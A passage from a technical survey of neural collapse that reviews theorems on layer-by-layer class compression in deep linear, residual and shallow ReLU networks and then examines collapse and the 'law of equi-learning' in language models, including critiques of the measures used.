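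dδ/dt = −(WᵀW + λ_H I)δ.

The difference between two features of the same class shrinks in every direction that the classifier uses, and in all directions if λ_H is positive. The harder part of the proof is showing that the class means don't move together just as fast. Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed proved that when λ_H is zero, total within-class variance falls and between-class variance rises. When λ_H is positive, between-class variance may also shrink, but more slowly than within-class variance. In both cases, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance strictly decreases until it reaches zero.

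Time in the flow is not depth, so the result has only a narrow consequence for depth. For any H₀ with some spread within its classes, there is a threshold for β above which the new features have a lower trace ratio than H₀. This describes training one layer at a time, in which each new layer sits on top of frozen ones and changes the features only slightly. The researchers trained a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 in this way, adding up to ten hidden layers, and the spread fell with each addition. The theorem doesn't cover the usual practice of training all layers together. Nor does it give the size of each reduction, so it can't explain why the factors in He and Su's networks are equal. The reductions could even get smaller with each layer, so that the trace ratio levels off well above zero.

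The features in this model can also move independently, whereas a real layer applies the same function to every example. If two images with different labels have nearly the same features in H₀, the model can separate them in a way that a single layer might not be able to.

When H₀ is close to collapse, each remaining deviation within a class passes to the next layer multiplied by a factor between 1 − √(λ_H/λ_W)/β and 1. A stronger penalty on the features lowers this factor, but a stronger penalty on the classifier doesn't. The researchers checked this on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using weight decay in the lower layers in place of the penalty on features. Doubling or removing weight decay in those layers changed the degree of collapse more than doing the same in the final classifier.

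### The missing data

The unconstrained features model does not include the images. Its solution depends on the number of classes, the number of examples and the penalties, so it is the same for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and random labels. That is acceptable in a theory of the end state, since networks also collapse when they fit random labels, but it is a serious gap in a theory of how the layers produce it. The model can't explain why, in real networks, wrong labels push the separation of classes into later layers and harder datasets compress more slowly with depth.

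The best features in the model could also differ from the best features for a real network. Weight decay acts on weights, and how much weight a network needs to produce certain features depends on the images. The penalty on ‖H‖² ignores this dependence. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, answered this objection for networks with skip connections and a normalisation step that fixes the length of the features. They proved that, as the number of blocks grows, the whole network's best solutions approach the collapsed solutions of a model with free features. The result needs only mild assumptions on the data and covers both squared error and cross-entropy.

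A rough calculation suggests why the images stop mattering. Suppose B blocks move the features a total distance D, each by D/B. If the weights in a block are proportional to the distance it moves the features, the squared weights add up to about B(D/B)² = D²/B. With enough blocks, even a complicated rearrangement of the images adds almost nothing to the weight decay penalty. This works for blocks with one weight matrix. With two matrices per block the penalty doesn't vanish, which is consistent with Súkeník and colleagues needing a weight decay that shrinks with depth in that case. They also found more collapse in deeper ResNets and Vision Transformers.

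This makes free features a reasonable model of the best possible solution for very deep networks of this kind. The proof doesn't show that training finds that solution. It also leaves open how the features change from block to block, because many different ways of changing them become equally good under the training objective. Describing those changes requires a theory that includes the data, the depth and the width, and Gawade and colleagues point out that most analyses of collapse leave these out.

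## Theory that starts from the data and the weights

When the analysis includes the input data, the easiest networks to study are *deep linear networks*, which multiply the input by one weight matrix after another, with no non-linear function in between. Their output is a linear function of the input however many layers they have, but adding layers changes how training divides the computation among the weight matrices. Two groups have derived a compression factor per layer for these networks. Results for non-linear networks cover fewer layers, and most don't give a compression rate.

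### A geometric rate in deep linear networks

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, studied networks of L weight matrices that fit C classes of n examples each with squared error. They proved that the trace ratio shrinks by nearly the same factor at every layer, given four assumptions:

- The inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are training examples. They are also nearly perpendicular to each other and have lengths close to 1. The inner product of two examples is at most θ divided by the number of examples, with θ below 1/4.
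- The product of all the weight matrices is the smallest matrix that fits the labels exactly, as measured by the sum of its squared entries.
- Neighbouring weight matrices are *balanced*, which means that W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} = W_lW_lᵀ. All layers then have the same singular values. The last pair may differ by a small amount δ.
- Each weight matrix below the last has C large singular values. All but C of the others lie just below a small common value ε.

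The compression factor follows from what the weights do in different directions. Suppose the inputs are exactly perpendicular and have length 1. A class mean then has length 1/√n, and the network has to send it to a target of length 1, so it stretches that direction by √n in total. Because the layers are balanced, each contributes an equal share, n^(1/(2L)). Differences between examples of the same class lie in other directions, which each layer multiplies by ε. So between-class variance grows by n^(1/L) per layer, within-class variance shrinks by ε², and each layer multiplies the trace ratio by about

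ε² / n^(1/L).

Wang and colleagues tested this on six-layer linear networks with three classes of ten examples each. They set ε, the scale of the starting weights, to 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, for which the formula gives factors of about 0.007, 0.06 and 0.17. The measured trace ratios fell geometrically, between the theorem's upper and lower bounds.

The theorem applies only to very fast compression. It requires ε to be at most a quarter of n^(1/(2L)), so the factor per layer is at most about 1/16. In He and Su's 20-layer network, each layer multiplied fuzziness by 0.818, so a sixteenfold reduction took about 14 layers.

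Wang and colleagues could prove the assumptions about the weights in only one case. The inputs are exactly perpendicular and have as many dimensions as there are examples, the weight matrices start as scaled rotations, and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps and reaches a perfect fit. In that case, δ depends on the starting scale. The theorem's strict limit on δ requires a starting scale below about 0.017 in the six-layer example, so each layer compresses about 5,000-fold. The tests used much larger starting scales and still matched the formula, so the conditions are probably stricter than necessary.

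The assumption that most singular values stay at ε has better support. In *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks*, Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2023) proved that gradient descent from scaled rotations changes each weight matrix in only 2C directions if the inputs are *whitened* (rescaled to have the same spread in every direction). With ten classes and 1,024 units per layer, training changes 20 directions and leaves the other 1,004 as they started. Adding weight decay λ with learning rate η multiplies the singular values in those other directions by 1 − ηλ at every step. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, they fall to 37% of their starting value after 20,000 steps. In the formula above, this would make the factor at each layer about seven times smaller, which is a simple reason for weight decay to strengthen NC1 at every layer.

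Wang and colleagues also give a rate for the separation between classes, which they measure as one minus the largest cosine between two class means. They describe it as growing linearly with depth, but they proved only that at layer l it is at least

1 − 32(θ + 4δ)(2 − (l + 1)/L),

minus a term that vanishes for large classes. With θ = δ = 0.001 and six layers, this lower bound rises from 0.73 at the first layer to 0.84 at the fifth. A rising lower bound doesn't prove that the separation itself rises. In this case there is also almost nothing to gain, because nearly perpendicular inputs have nearly perpendicular class means. With three classes, the separation of the raw inputs is already above 0.999.

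In the experiments that started from scaled rotations, separation did rise roughly linearly. With the usual random starting weights, the trace ratio still fell geometrically, but the paper is inconsistent about separation. The text describes an approximately linear rise, while the plot's caption states that the pattern disappears. The evidence is therefore much stronger for a constant compression factor than for a linear rise in separation.

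### Depth divided by width

Gawade and colleagues derived a compression factor that depends on the number of units per layer, unlike the one in Wang and colleagues' formula. They treat a deep linear network as a Bayesian model, in which the weights have a Gaussian probability distribution before training and the labels make some weights more probable than others. They solve for the most probable matrix of inner products between the training examples at each layer instead of following the weights.

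Their main assumption is that the inner products of the inputs take only three values: one for an example with itself, one for two examples of the same class, and one for two examples of different classes. Two numbers then describe how far the classes spread, λ_W within classes and λ_B between them. Each layer multiplies λ_W by t_W and λ_B by t_B, apart from a rescaling that affects both equally. So if NC1 at layer l is the trace ratio there,

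NC1(l) = NC1(0) · (t_W / t_B)^l.

The factors are the same at every layer because of a conserved quantity. The theory pairs each of the two spreads with a quantity computed backwards through the layers, starting from the labels at the output. Each layer multiplies the spread, going forwards, and its paired quantity, going backwards, by the same factor. Their product is therefore the same at every layer, and t depends only on that product and the width.

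With N units per layer and little noise in the labels,

t_W = 1 − C/N and t_B = 1 + (r − C)/N.

Here r is n divided by λ_B at the last hidden layer. It is large when the labels differ much more between classes than the features at that layer do. All examples of a class have the same label, so t_W contains no r. Since r is positive, t_B is always larger than t_W, so every layer compresses the classes.

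If a network has five classes, 256 units per layer and 16 hidden layers, and r is 50, then t_W = 1 − 5/256 = 0.980 and t_B = 1 + 45/256 = 1.176. Each layer shrinks the within-class variance by about 2% and increases the between-class variance by about 18%. The trace ratio is therefore multiplied by 0.980/1.176 = 0.834 at each layer, and after 16 layers it is 0.834¹⁶ ≈ 0.055 of its starting value. Most of this change comes from the class means moving apart, whereas in Wang and colleagues' networks most of it comes from the shrinking spread within classes.

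In practice r can't be chosen freely, because it depends on the data, the depth and the width through the equation

μ = r · t_B^L,

where L is the number of hidden layers and μ is the value r would have if training didn't change the inner products. In the example μ is about 667. Keeping μ fixed and changing the size of the network gives the following results.

| Units per layer | Hidden layers | r | Factor per layer | Share of the trace ratio left |
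|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 16 | 50 | 0.834 | 0.055 |
| 512 | 16 | 78 | 0.866 | 0.100 |
| 512 | 32 | 49 | 0.912 | 0.053 |

Doubling the width alone weakens the total compression, and doubling the depth as well restores it. Gawade and colleagues proved that, for wide networks, depth and width affect total compression only through their ratio τ = L/N. The share that remains tends to e^(−x), where x solves x·eˣ = μτ·e^(Cτ). In the example, τ = 1/16 gives 0.052. A network that gets wider at a fixed depth eventually stops compressing, because very wide networks of this kind can fit the labels with almost no change to their features. Wang and colleagues avoid this by starting their networks from small weights.

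Making the classes easier to tell apart can raise or lower the rate of compression per layer. The rate rises if the examples cluster more tightly around their class centres. It falls if the centres move further apart while the clusters stay the same size, because the centres then already supply more of the difference between classes that the labels require.

Gawade and colleagues compared the theory with trained networks. They trained ten linear networks, each with 16 hidden layers of 256 units, on four classes of ten examples each, adding random noise to every training step to imitate the Bayesian model. The trace ratio fell more slowly than predicted in the first layers and then followed the predicted factor. They also trained non-linear networks with three hidden layers on classes whose centres were not equally far apart. For these networks, an approximate version of the theory correctly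 predicted that NC1, NC2 and NC3 would all improve with depth. The match was best at the first hidden layer, and deeper layers collapsed more strongly than predicted.

These tests support the constant factor in linear networks but not the depth-to-width law. Gawade and colleagues checked that law only against numerical solutions of their own equations, and they leave open whether trained networks follow it when the number of layers times the number of examples is not small compared with the width. In He and Su's 20-layer networks, that product was about 190 times the width. The assumption about the inputs also makes NC2 and NC3 hold perfectly at every layer, so the theory can't describe how the class means become evenly spread.

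### Deep networks with non-linear layers

Jacot and colleagues proved that training can produce NC1 in a network with non-linear layers, as long as at least two linear layers follow them. If the network fits the labels, the last weight matrix maps the features of all examples in a class to the same target. Any difference between the features of two such examples must then lie in directions that the last matrix maps to zero. But if the last two matrices are balanced, the second-to-last produces no output in those directions, so the difference is zero.

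Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, weight decay makes the imbalance between two neighbouring linear layers shrink exponentially, whereas without weight decay the imbalance never changes. Training therefore has a short phase in which the network fits the labels, and a longer one, lasting roughly 1/λ, in which the linear layers become balanced and the classes collapse. Sakamoto and Sato's bounds on the timing of collapse depend on weight decay in the same way.

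The proof requires the first layer to have at least as many units as there are training examples (50,000 for CIFAR-10). No later layer can be wider than the one before it, the activation function must be smooth and always increasing (which excludes the ordinary ReLU), and the second layer must start with much smaller weights than the others. Under these conditions, the theorem describes how the network changes during training, which most theory of neural collapse does not.

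The results for NC2 and NC3 are weaker, because they hold only for solutions close to the best possible one or solutions that remain stable when the learning rate is large. Balance also helps here, because balanced layers share the stretching equally. If the linear layers together stretch one direction 100 times as much as another, the ratio is 10 for each of two balanced layers and about 1.6 for each of ten. With many linear layers, the last matrix therefore treats all the classes almost equally. The low-rank solutions that Súkeník and colleagues found in 2024 can't arise in these layers, because with no ReLU above them, the layers need at least C directions to fit C classes.

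Jacot and colleagues confirmed this on MNIST with fully connected networks and on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20 followed by extra layers. Adding linear layers clearly improved NC2 at the last layer and had little effect on NC1. As they increased the number of non-linear layers from 4 to 12, the networks used the ReLU less, but the last non-linear layers always relied on it heavily.

Súkeník and colleagues also worked out how fast the best solutions for ResNets and transformers approach collapse as blocks are added. Apart from logarithmic factors, the distance from collapse shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of blocks. At that rate, a network four times as deep would be about half as far from collapse, and its trace ratio, which depends on squared distances, would be about a quarter as large. The rate applies to the last layer of increasingly deep networks, not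 to successive layers of one network.

Their trained networks had 2 to 34 blocks, with each layer 64 units wide. Deeper networks had stronger collapse at the last layer, roughly following the power law that the theory suggests, on film reviews as well as images. Since gradient descent found these solutions, the theorem about optima seems relevant to ordinary training, at least for small networks.

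The theorem also covers any fixed number of layers at the end, such as the last three blocks of a very deep network, but not a fixed share of the layers, such as the last tenth. The proof uses a network that moves the training examples to their final positions one at a time, with a separate group of blocks for each example. This shows how low the training objective of a good solution can be, but a trained network probably moves all the examples at once, in which case compression would begin earlier.

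An earlier proof that NC1 and NC2 improve steadily across the blocks of a ResNet assumes that each example moves in a straight line from its input to its final position. Súkeník and colleagues point out that this is not always possible. Suppose two examples from different classes start at 1 and −1 and have to swap places, moving at the same speed. They meet at 0, and no later block can separate them.

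### Networks with one or two hidden layers

Shallow networks can't be used to measure a rate of compression across many layers, but they can be used to study when a single layer is able to collapse the data. In *Beyond Unconstrained Features*, Hong and Ling (2024) determined when this happens for the global minimizers of ReLU networks, with penalties on the classifier's weights and on the features. The model with free features has the same penalties, but here the network has to compute the features from real inputs.

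In a network with one hidden layer, collapsed features are never negative and the class means are perpendicular, so each unit can respond to only one class. Such a unit needs weights that give the same positive value for all n examples of its class and a value of zero or less for every other example. Giving the n examples the same value means solving n equations with one unknown per input dimension. If n is larger than the number of input dimensions, these equations usually have no solution, however many units the layer has. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 input dimensions and 5,000 training images per class, so a single hidden layer usually can't collapse its features completely.

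Collapse is certain if the inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many input dimensions as examples in total. If the inputs are drawn from C normally distributed clouds, about half as many dimensions are enough, and fewer if the clouds are tight. A second hidden layer removes this limit, because a wide enough first layer with random weights makes the examples linearly independent, and the second layer can then collapse them. The required width grows like n log n for n examples, which is over 500,000 for CIFAR-10 even before including a factor that depends on the data. The very wide first layer used by Jacot and colleagues similarly makes the details of the inputs matter less.

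Hong and Ling also studied a simplified network with two hidden units. When the inputs have many more dimensions than there are examples, the network can collapse the training set even if the classes are mostly noise, but it then makes many errors on new examples.

Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, analyzed the training of a network with one hidden layer, using cross-entropy with no weight decay, infinitely small steps and very small starting weights. They assumed that any two inputs have a positive inner product if they belong to the same class and a negative one if they don't. Raw images can't satisfy this condition because their pixel values are never negative, but Min and colleagues found that some simple real data nearly satisfy it.

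Early in training, the weights stay small but change direction, and the features of different classes become perpendicular. Later, the weights grow and the network widens the margin between classes, which brings the features of each class onto a single line. They don't reach a single point, because their lengths can still differ. So the trace ratio need not go to zero, but rescaling every feature vector to length 1 would complete the collapse. This is evidence that a tendency towards collapse doesn't depend on weight decay.

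### How far the theorems apply to measured classifiers

| Result | Network | Layers covered | What it describes | Rate per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Linear | All | Trained weights with assumed properties | Yes |
| Gawade and colleagues | Linear | All | Most probable features, given the labels | Yes |
| Jacot and colleagues | Non-linear, then at least two linear layers | Last hidden layer | Training for NC1, mostly optima for NC2 and NC3 | No |
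| Súkeník and colleagues | ResNets and transformers | Last layer and any fixed number before it | Optima | No |
| Hong and Ling | ReLU, one or two hidden layers | Last hidden layer | Optima | No |
| Min and colleagues | ReLU, one hidden layer | The hidden layer | Training | No |

The two theorems with a rate per layer don't explain He and Su's constant factor, because they concern a different quantity. If the inputs are exactly perpendicular and equally long, the difference between an example and its class mean is perpendicular to every class mean. Separation fuzziness counts only the spread along the directions of the class means, so it is already zero for the raw inputs. Under Gawade and colleagues' assumption, it is zero at every layer. Both theorems therefore describe how a network lowers the trace ratio by removing variation unrelated to the classes. He and Su's networks also had to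 reduce the overlap between classes, and a linear layer can't separate classes that aren't already linearly separable.

Deep linear networks are a better model of a classifier's later layers, after the early ones have separated the classes. Wang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by comparing an eight-layer ReLU network with one whose last five layers were linear. In both networks, the trace ratio kept falling through the later layers, and the rank of the features fell too. Two other findings support the linear model. Jacot and colleagues found that deeper networks use the ReLU less, and Beaglehole and colleagues found that the weight matrices cause most of the fall in the trace ratio.

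However, the features that enter those later layers don't satisfy Wang and colleagues' assumptions, because they are already clustered by class and usually have far fewer dimensions than there are training examples. Gawade and colleagues' assumption is more realistic there, since the inner products of nearly collapsed features take almost only three values. That could be why their linear networks matched the predicted factor better after the first few layers.

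The six theorems also leave out batch normalisation, without which He and Su often found no straight line. A constant factor in deep linear networks therefore can't fully explain the straight lines in ReLU networks, where the pattern also depends on the learning rate and the noise in training. Súkeník and colleagues list the change in collapse from layer to layer as an open problem for ResNets and transformers, the architectures that most large classifiers use.

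## Language models measured by the next token

A language model is also a classifier. Given the text up to some point, it computes a feature vector for the last token and scores each token in its vocabulary by the inner product of that vector with the vocabulary token's weight vector. Training raises the score of the token that came next. The classes are therefore the possible next tokens, and every position in the training text is an example. For instance, the class mean of the comma is the average feature vector over all contexts followed by a comma.

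### Four missing conditions

In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan list four conditions under which neural collapse usually appears, and this task meets none of them.

Standard neural collapse assumes that the features have enough dimensions for a perfect simplex frame of all the classes. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and Llama 3.1 about 128,000, but their features have far fewer dimensions. Standard neural collapse also assumes equal class sizes, but in natural text a few tokens are very common and most are rare.

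The third condition, that identical inputs have the same label, fails in the children's stories that Wu and Papyan used as training text. Over half of the sequences start with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in only about three-quarters of those. The model computes the same features for the same words, so one feature vector belongs to several classes. If every example sat exactly on its class mean, as NC1 requires, the means of those classes would coincide, which would violate NC2. The loss can't reach zero either. If there were only two possible continuations, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, the lowest possible loss at that position would be about 0.56.

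The fourth condition is training far past the point of zero error. Most language models train on their text at most a few times and never reach that point.

Transformers approach collapse when the conditions hold. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on made-up languages. In the simplest one, each input combined a meaningless ID with a shade and a kind of shape, such as "dark red" and "small circle", and the answer was one of eight colour-shape pairs. Early in training, classes that shared a colour or a shape had similar features, although nothing in the labels links "red circle" to "red square". With enough capacity and training time (up to 10,000 epochs), this structure faded and the classes moved towards being equally far apart. The pattern set by the labels was generally strongest near the output, while the colour and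 shape structure could survive in earlier layers.

They also cast doubt on how much the third condition matters. A context of several hundred words almost never occurs twice, so it has only one next token in the training data. A large enough model could in principle memorise the next token for every such context and collapse. On this view, the small number of passes over the data is a bigger obstacle to collapse than ambiguity, at least for long contexts.

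### Collapse at the last layer

Wu and Papyan trained small models on TinyStories, short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote with a young child's vocabulary. The stories use 29,233 different tokens, with about 16,000 examples per token on average and a standard deviation of more than 32,000. The models had 1 to 12 layers, features of 64 to 1,024 dimensions, and 3.4 million to 205 million parameters. Training lasted 1, 3 or 10 epochs, with a weight decay of 0.0005 or 0.1.

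Because a simplex frame is impossible here, they added relaxed versions of two properties. For NC2, they measured how evenly the class means spread over a sphere after rescaling them to the same length. For NC3, they measured whether the alignment between weights and class means is equally good for all tokens, even if it isn't perfect for any of them.

To separate the effect of collapse from the effect of model size, they also trained 21 copies of a small model (two layers, 768 dimensions, one epoch) that differed only in the order of the training data. The last two columns of the table show how strongly each property correlated with the loss on new text across these copies.

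| Property | What it measures | Trend in larger or longer-trained models | R² | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC1 | Spread within classes | Falls | 0.19 | 0.049 |
| NC2 | Equal lengths of class means | Improves | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| NC2 | Equal angles | Worsens with size | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| NC2, relaxed | Even spread over a sphere | Improves | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| NC3 | Alignment of weights and means | Improves with training, not with size | 0.32 | 0.006 |
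| NC3, relaxed | Equal alignment across tokens | Improves with width, worsens with depth | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| NC4 | Agreement with the nearest-mean rule | Improves | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

Increasing weight decay strengthened most of the neural collapse properties, as moderate decay does in image classifiers. Across models of all sizes, those that scored better on these properties generally had lower loss on new text.

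The evidence from the 21 copies is mixed. With seven tests, a cautious significance threshold would be 0.05/7, or about 0.007. Only the even spread, the alignment and the nearest-mean agreement pass it, and NC1, the property that gives collapse its name, is among those that fail. The relaxed form of NC3 seemed to track the loss across models of different sizes but had no relation to it among the copies, so model size probably explains that correlation. As Wu and Papyan note, results from one small architecture trained for one epoch may also reveal little about large models.

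The NC1 trend has a further problem because its measure depends on scale. The measure is class-distance normalised variance divided once more by the squared distance between the class means, which gives more weight to pairs of tokens that are hard to tell apart. If a model doubled all its features, class-distance normalised variance would stay the same, but this measure would fall to a quarter of its value. The class means did grow longer with width and training in the models tested, so some of the apparent collapse may only reflect this growth.

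*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) documents this mistake in an earlier version, which the author withdrew. That version reported that the spread within classes improved 145-fold from the smallest to the largest of the Pythia models, a family of open language models. A factor of 64 came from the increase in feature dimensions from 512 to 4,096. With the ordinary measure, the trend was flat or slightly reversed. Agreement with the nearest-mean rule doesn't depend on scale, so it is better evidence that larger models move towards collapse.

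As expected, in Wu and Papyan's largest and longest-trained model, 13 of 15 words with several meanings, such as "spring" and "ring", had class means closer to the centre than the average token did. Contexts where "spring" means the season and contexts where it means a metal coil pull its mean in different directions. First names such as "Donald" and "Laura", which are used more uniformly, mostly had about half the average spread.

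### Leftover spread as stored information

Language models may only ever collapse partly. Abrahao argues that the remaining spread holds information about the context, rather than being a sign of unfinished training.

Abrahao groups tokens into ten broad categories by the similarity of their class means, then divides the total variance into three parts: the spread of examples around their token's mean, of token means around their category's mean, and of category means around the overall mean. For example, suppose the features have one dimension and there are four equally common tokens. The mean is 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", so their category's mean is 1. The mean is −2 for "ran" and 0 for "sat", so their category's mean is −1. If examples vary around each token's mean with a variance of 8, the three parts are 8, 1 and 1, or 80%, 10% and 10% of the total.

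Abrahao measured these shares on Wikipedia text in 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features came from the layer just below the last.

| Part of the variance | 13 models | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Context, within one token | 79–91% | 69% |
| Token identity, within a category | 4–13% | 4% |
| Broad categories | 4–12% | 28% |

GPT-2 XL is an outlier because the means of its categories lie almost on one line. In the other models, the shares stay in these ranges across a hundredfold difference in size and show no consistent trend with size within the three families. Measuring about 25,000 tokens instead of about 500 hardly changed the shares.

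These features are far from collapsed. Within-token shares of 79% and 91% correspond to trace ratios of about 3.8 and 10, whereas Rangamani and colleagues counted a classifier's layer as collapsed only when the within-class share fell below about 20%.

The theoretical part of the argument concerns two tokens a and b in the same category. Let q be the probability that the model gives to a when it has to choose between them. It depends on the features h only through the inner product u·h, where u is the difference between the two tokens' weight vectors. If the context affects the choice, q has to vary from one context to another, so the features have to vary along u. Abrahao makes this precise. Let D be the variance of the features within the category, q̄ the average of q, R an upper limit on the length of u, and I the information that the context provides about the choice. Then

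D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R².

The proof combines three bounds. The information I is at most Var(q)/(q̄(1 − q̄)), so a large I requires q to vary. The function that turns u·h into the probability q has a slope of at most 1/4, so Var(q) is at most Var(u·h)/16. Var(u·h) is at most R²D. If the two tokens are equally common and the context always determines which one comes next, I is ln 2, or about 0.69, so D must be at least about 2.8/R².

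This floor is weaker than the title suggests, because it applies to the spread within a category, not within a single token. In the example just given, all contexts that lead to token a could share one point, and all contexts that lead to token b another. Each token would then be perfectly collapsed, and the distance between the two points would supply the required variance. The floor also falls towards zero if the weights can grow without limit. The paper proves it only for categories of two tokens and leaves larger categories as a conjecture.

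In all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of forming categories, the spread of token means within a category was larger where the context provided more information about the choice of token. One model's information estimates also predicted how another model's token means were spread, with a median rank correlation of 0.76, so the pattern isn't just a result of taking both measurements from the same model. But the spread within single tokens, which makes up 79 to 91% of the variance, had no consistent relation to that information. Abrahao's data therefore support the storage account only for the 4 to 13% of the variance that belongs to token identity, and the account remains an interpretation for the rest.

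To predict well, a language model needs some spread among the features of contexts that share a next token. For example, a comma may be almost certain after one context and only 75% likely after another, and the model needs different features for the two contexts to give those different probabilities. This is a reasonable explanation for spread within a token, but nobody has shown that it accounts for most of the spread.

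Abrahao also corrects a common argument for simplex frames, that the average cosine between class means is close to −1/(C − 1). If the means are centred and equally long, the average is exactly −1/(C − 1) for any arrangement. For example, four class means pointing north, south, east and west have two pairs with a cosine of −1 and four pairs with a cosine of 0, for an average of −1/3, the same as in a perfect frame of four. An earlier version of Abrahao's paper had offered an average of about −0.10 for ten categories as evidence of a frame, but random groupings of the same tokens did as well or better. The 2020 study avoids this problem by tracking how much the cosines varied, as do Wu and Papyan, who found that the variation grew with model size.

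During training, the share of variance between categories rises and then falls, as in the made-up languages, but it doesn't keep falling. In the Pythia models it rose sharply between steps 32 and 64, peaked at 15 to 21% within about the first thousand steps, and dropped to about 6%. It then rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of the six model sizes. It didn't recover in Pythia-1B, and Abrahao doesn't know why. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 it fell from 20% early in training to 8%, rose to 12%, and ended at about 11%. The difference from the made-up languages is likely because Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis trained for thousands of epochs on data without ambiguity, and real language models are never trained that way.

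### The same factor at every layer

These results all concern the end of the network. For the layers below, He and Su have proposed the *law of equi-learning*, a counterpart to their law for classifiers. They reported it in 2024 and revised it in 2025.

It uses a new measure, the *prediction residual*. Every token has a number x, its position in the model's vocabulary. At each layer, He and Su fit a linear regression that predicts the number of the next token from the features of the current one. The residual is the share of the variance that the regression fails to explain,

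PR = Σ(x − x̂)² / Σ(x − x̄)²,

where x̂ is the regression's prediction and x̄ the average number. According to the law, each layer multiplies the residual by the same factor ρ, so that PR at layer l is about ρ^(l−1) times PR at the first layer.

They tested 20 models, from GPT-1 with 117 million parameters to models with 14 billion. Most are transformers, but RWKV and Mamba carry a running summary of the text forward instead of attending to all earlier tokens. For each model, they computed the residuals on eight collections of text and used the collection that gave the straightest line. The table shows the correlation between log PR and layer number for eight of the models.

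| Model | Best text collection | Correlation | Worst text collection | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | BookCorpus | −0.997 | RedPajama | −0.884 |
| GPT-2 XL | BookCorpus | −0.994 | OSCAR | −0.957 |
| Llama 1 13B | peS2o | −0.994 | BookCorpus | −0.956 |
| Llama 3 8B | BookCorpus | −0.993 | peS2o | −0.938 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | C4 | −0.988 | BookCorpus | −0.874 |
| Phi-2 | BookCorpus | −0.993 | peS2o | −0.890 |
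| RWKV 14B | C4 | −0.991 | RedPajama | −0.952 |
| Mamba 2.8B | BookCorpus | −0.997 | RedPajama | −0.966 |

Over all 20 models, the best collection gave correlations between −0.984 and −0.997. Further training on human feedback made little difference.

As with the classifier law, layers can change log PR by unequal amounts even when the correlation is this high. If the steps in log PR grew evenly across a 40-layer model, the last could be more than five times as large as the first with a correlation of −0.984. Choosing the best of eight collections also makes the law appear to fit better, much as choosing the best learning rate did for classifiers. He and Su suggest that the best collections are high-quality text similar to what the models trained on, and that models with better training data need better test data. That might explain why the law fits Llama 3 best on BookCorpus but not the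 earlier Llamas, but BookCorpus also gives the worst fit for every version of Mistral 7B.

The law emerges during training. He and Su followed Pythia-1B through its checkpoints from step 0, and 2.8-billion-parameter versions of GPT-2 over several epochs. The line was noisier in GPT-2 models trained on OSCAR, a web collection with many duplicates, than in those trained on C4. It was also noisier in most models without an extra step to normalise each token's features before the regression, just as the classifier law was often unclear without batch normalisation.

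The law failed for T5, which learned to restore missing stretches of text. It also failed for BERT, which learned to fill in hidden words, when the target of the regression was the next token. BERT reads the words on both sides of a position, so its features there can already contain the next token. The residual for such a model doesn't measure prediction, which may be why the law fails.

### How much the residual falls

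In GPT-1, ρ is 0.993. Its 12 layers give 11 steps, and 0.993¹¹ is about 0.93, so the layers after the first remove only about 7% of the residual. He and Su's 20-layer image classifier, with a factor of 0.818, removed about 98% of its fuzziness. At these rates, GPT-1 would need about 99 layers to halve its residual, and the classifier would need about 3.5 to halve its fuzziness.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since one measure is a share of unexplained variance and the other is a ratio of variances. A language model also can't remove the part of the residual that comes from inherent uncertainty about the next word. When a quantity falls by only 7% in total, falling by an equal factor at each layer looks almost the same as falling by an equal amount. If GPT-1's layers each removed the same amount, the first step would cut the residual by 0.68% and the last by 0.72%, and the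 plot of log PR would still be almost straight. In the classifier, the two patterns would give very different curves. The GPT-1 result therefore supports a steady improvement from layer to layer, but it doesn't establish that the improvement is geometric.

### What the index number measures

A bigger concern is that the regression predicts token numbers, which look arbitrary, rather than words. In the vocabulary of Wu and Papyan's models, "John" is number 7,554, "bat" is 8,664 and "Kyle" is 42,516. If the correct next token is "John", predicting "Kyle" produces a squared error nearly a thousand times larger than predicting "bat", though "Kyle" is a much more sensible guess.

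He and Su defend the measure by pointing to how vocabularies are built. *Byte pair encoding*, the usual method, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces into a new token. Each new token takes the next free number, so low numbers tend to belong to common pieces of text. To test whether this order matters, they shuffled the numbers. The residual still fell with depth, but the straight line became much less clear. They conclude that the law depends on structure in this order.

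The shuffling test supports that conclusion, but it also limits what the law describes. If the token numbers partly reflect frequency, a layer can lower the residual just by better predicting whether the next token is common or rare, which is only a small part of predicting the next word. A model could also predict every word correctly and still have a high residual, because the regression requires the token number to be a linear function of the features.

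He and Su also tried separation fuzziness, with next tokens as the classes. It fell with depth too, again without a clear straight line. They attribute the lack of a clear line to the size of the vocabulary and to similar contexts having different continuations, two ways in which language models fail to meet the conditions for neural collapse. They leave open why the law appears with their measure and not with others. The fall with depth is more robust than the law, since it also appears with fuzziness and with shuffled token numbers. The constant factor depends on the order of the vocabulary, the choice of text and the normalisation.

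### Evidence that layers contribute unequally

He and Su conclude that every layer contributes equally to prediction. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) reached a different view in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* Each transformer layer adds its output to a running total, and they compared the size of each addition with the size of the total. In Llama 3.1 70B, on ten school maths problems, this ratio was steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle and grew again only in the last few layers.

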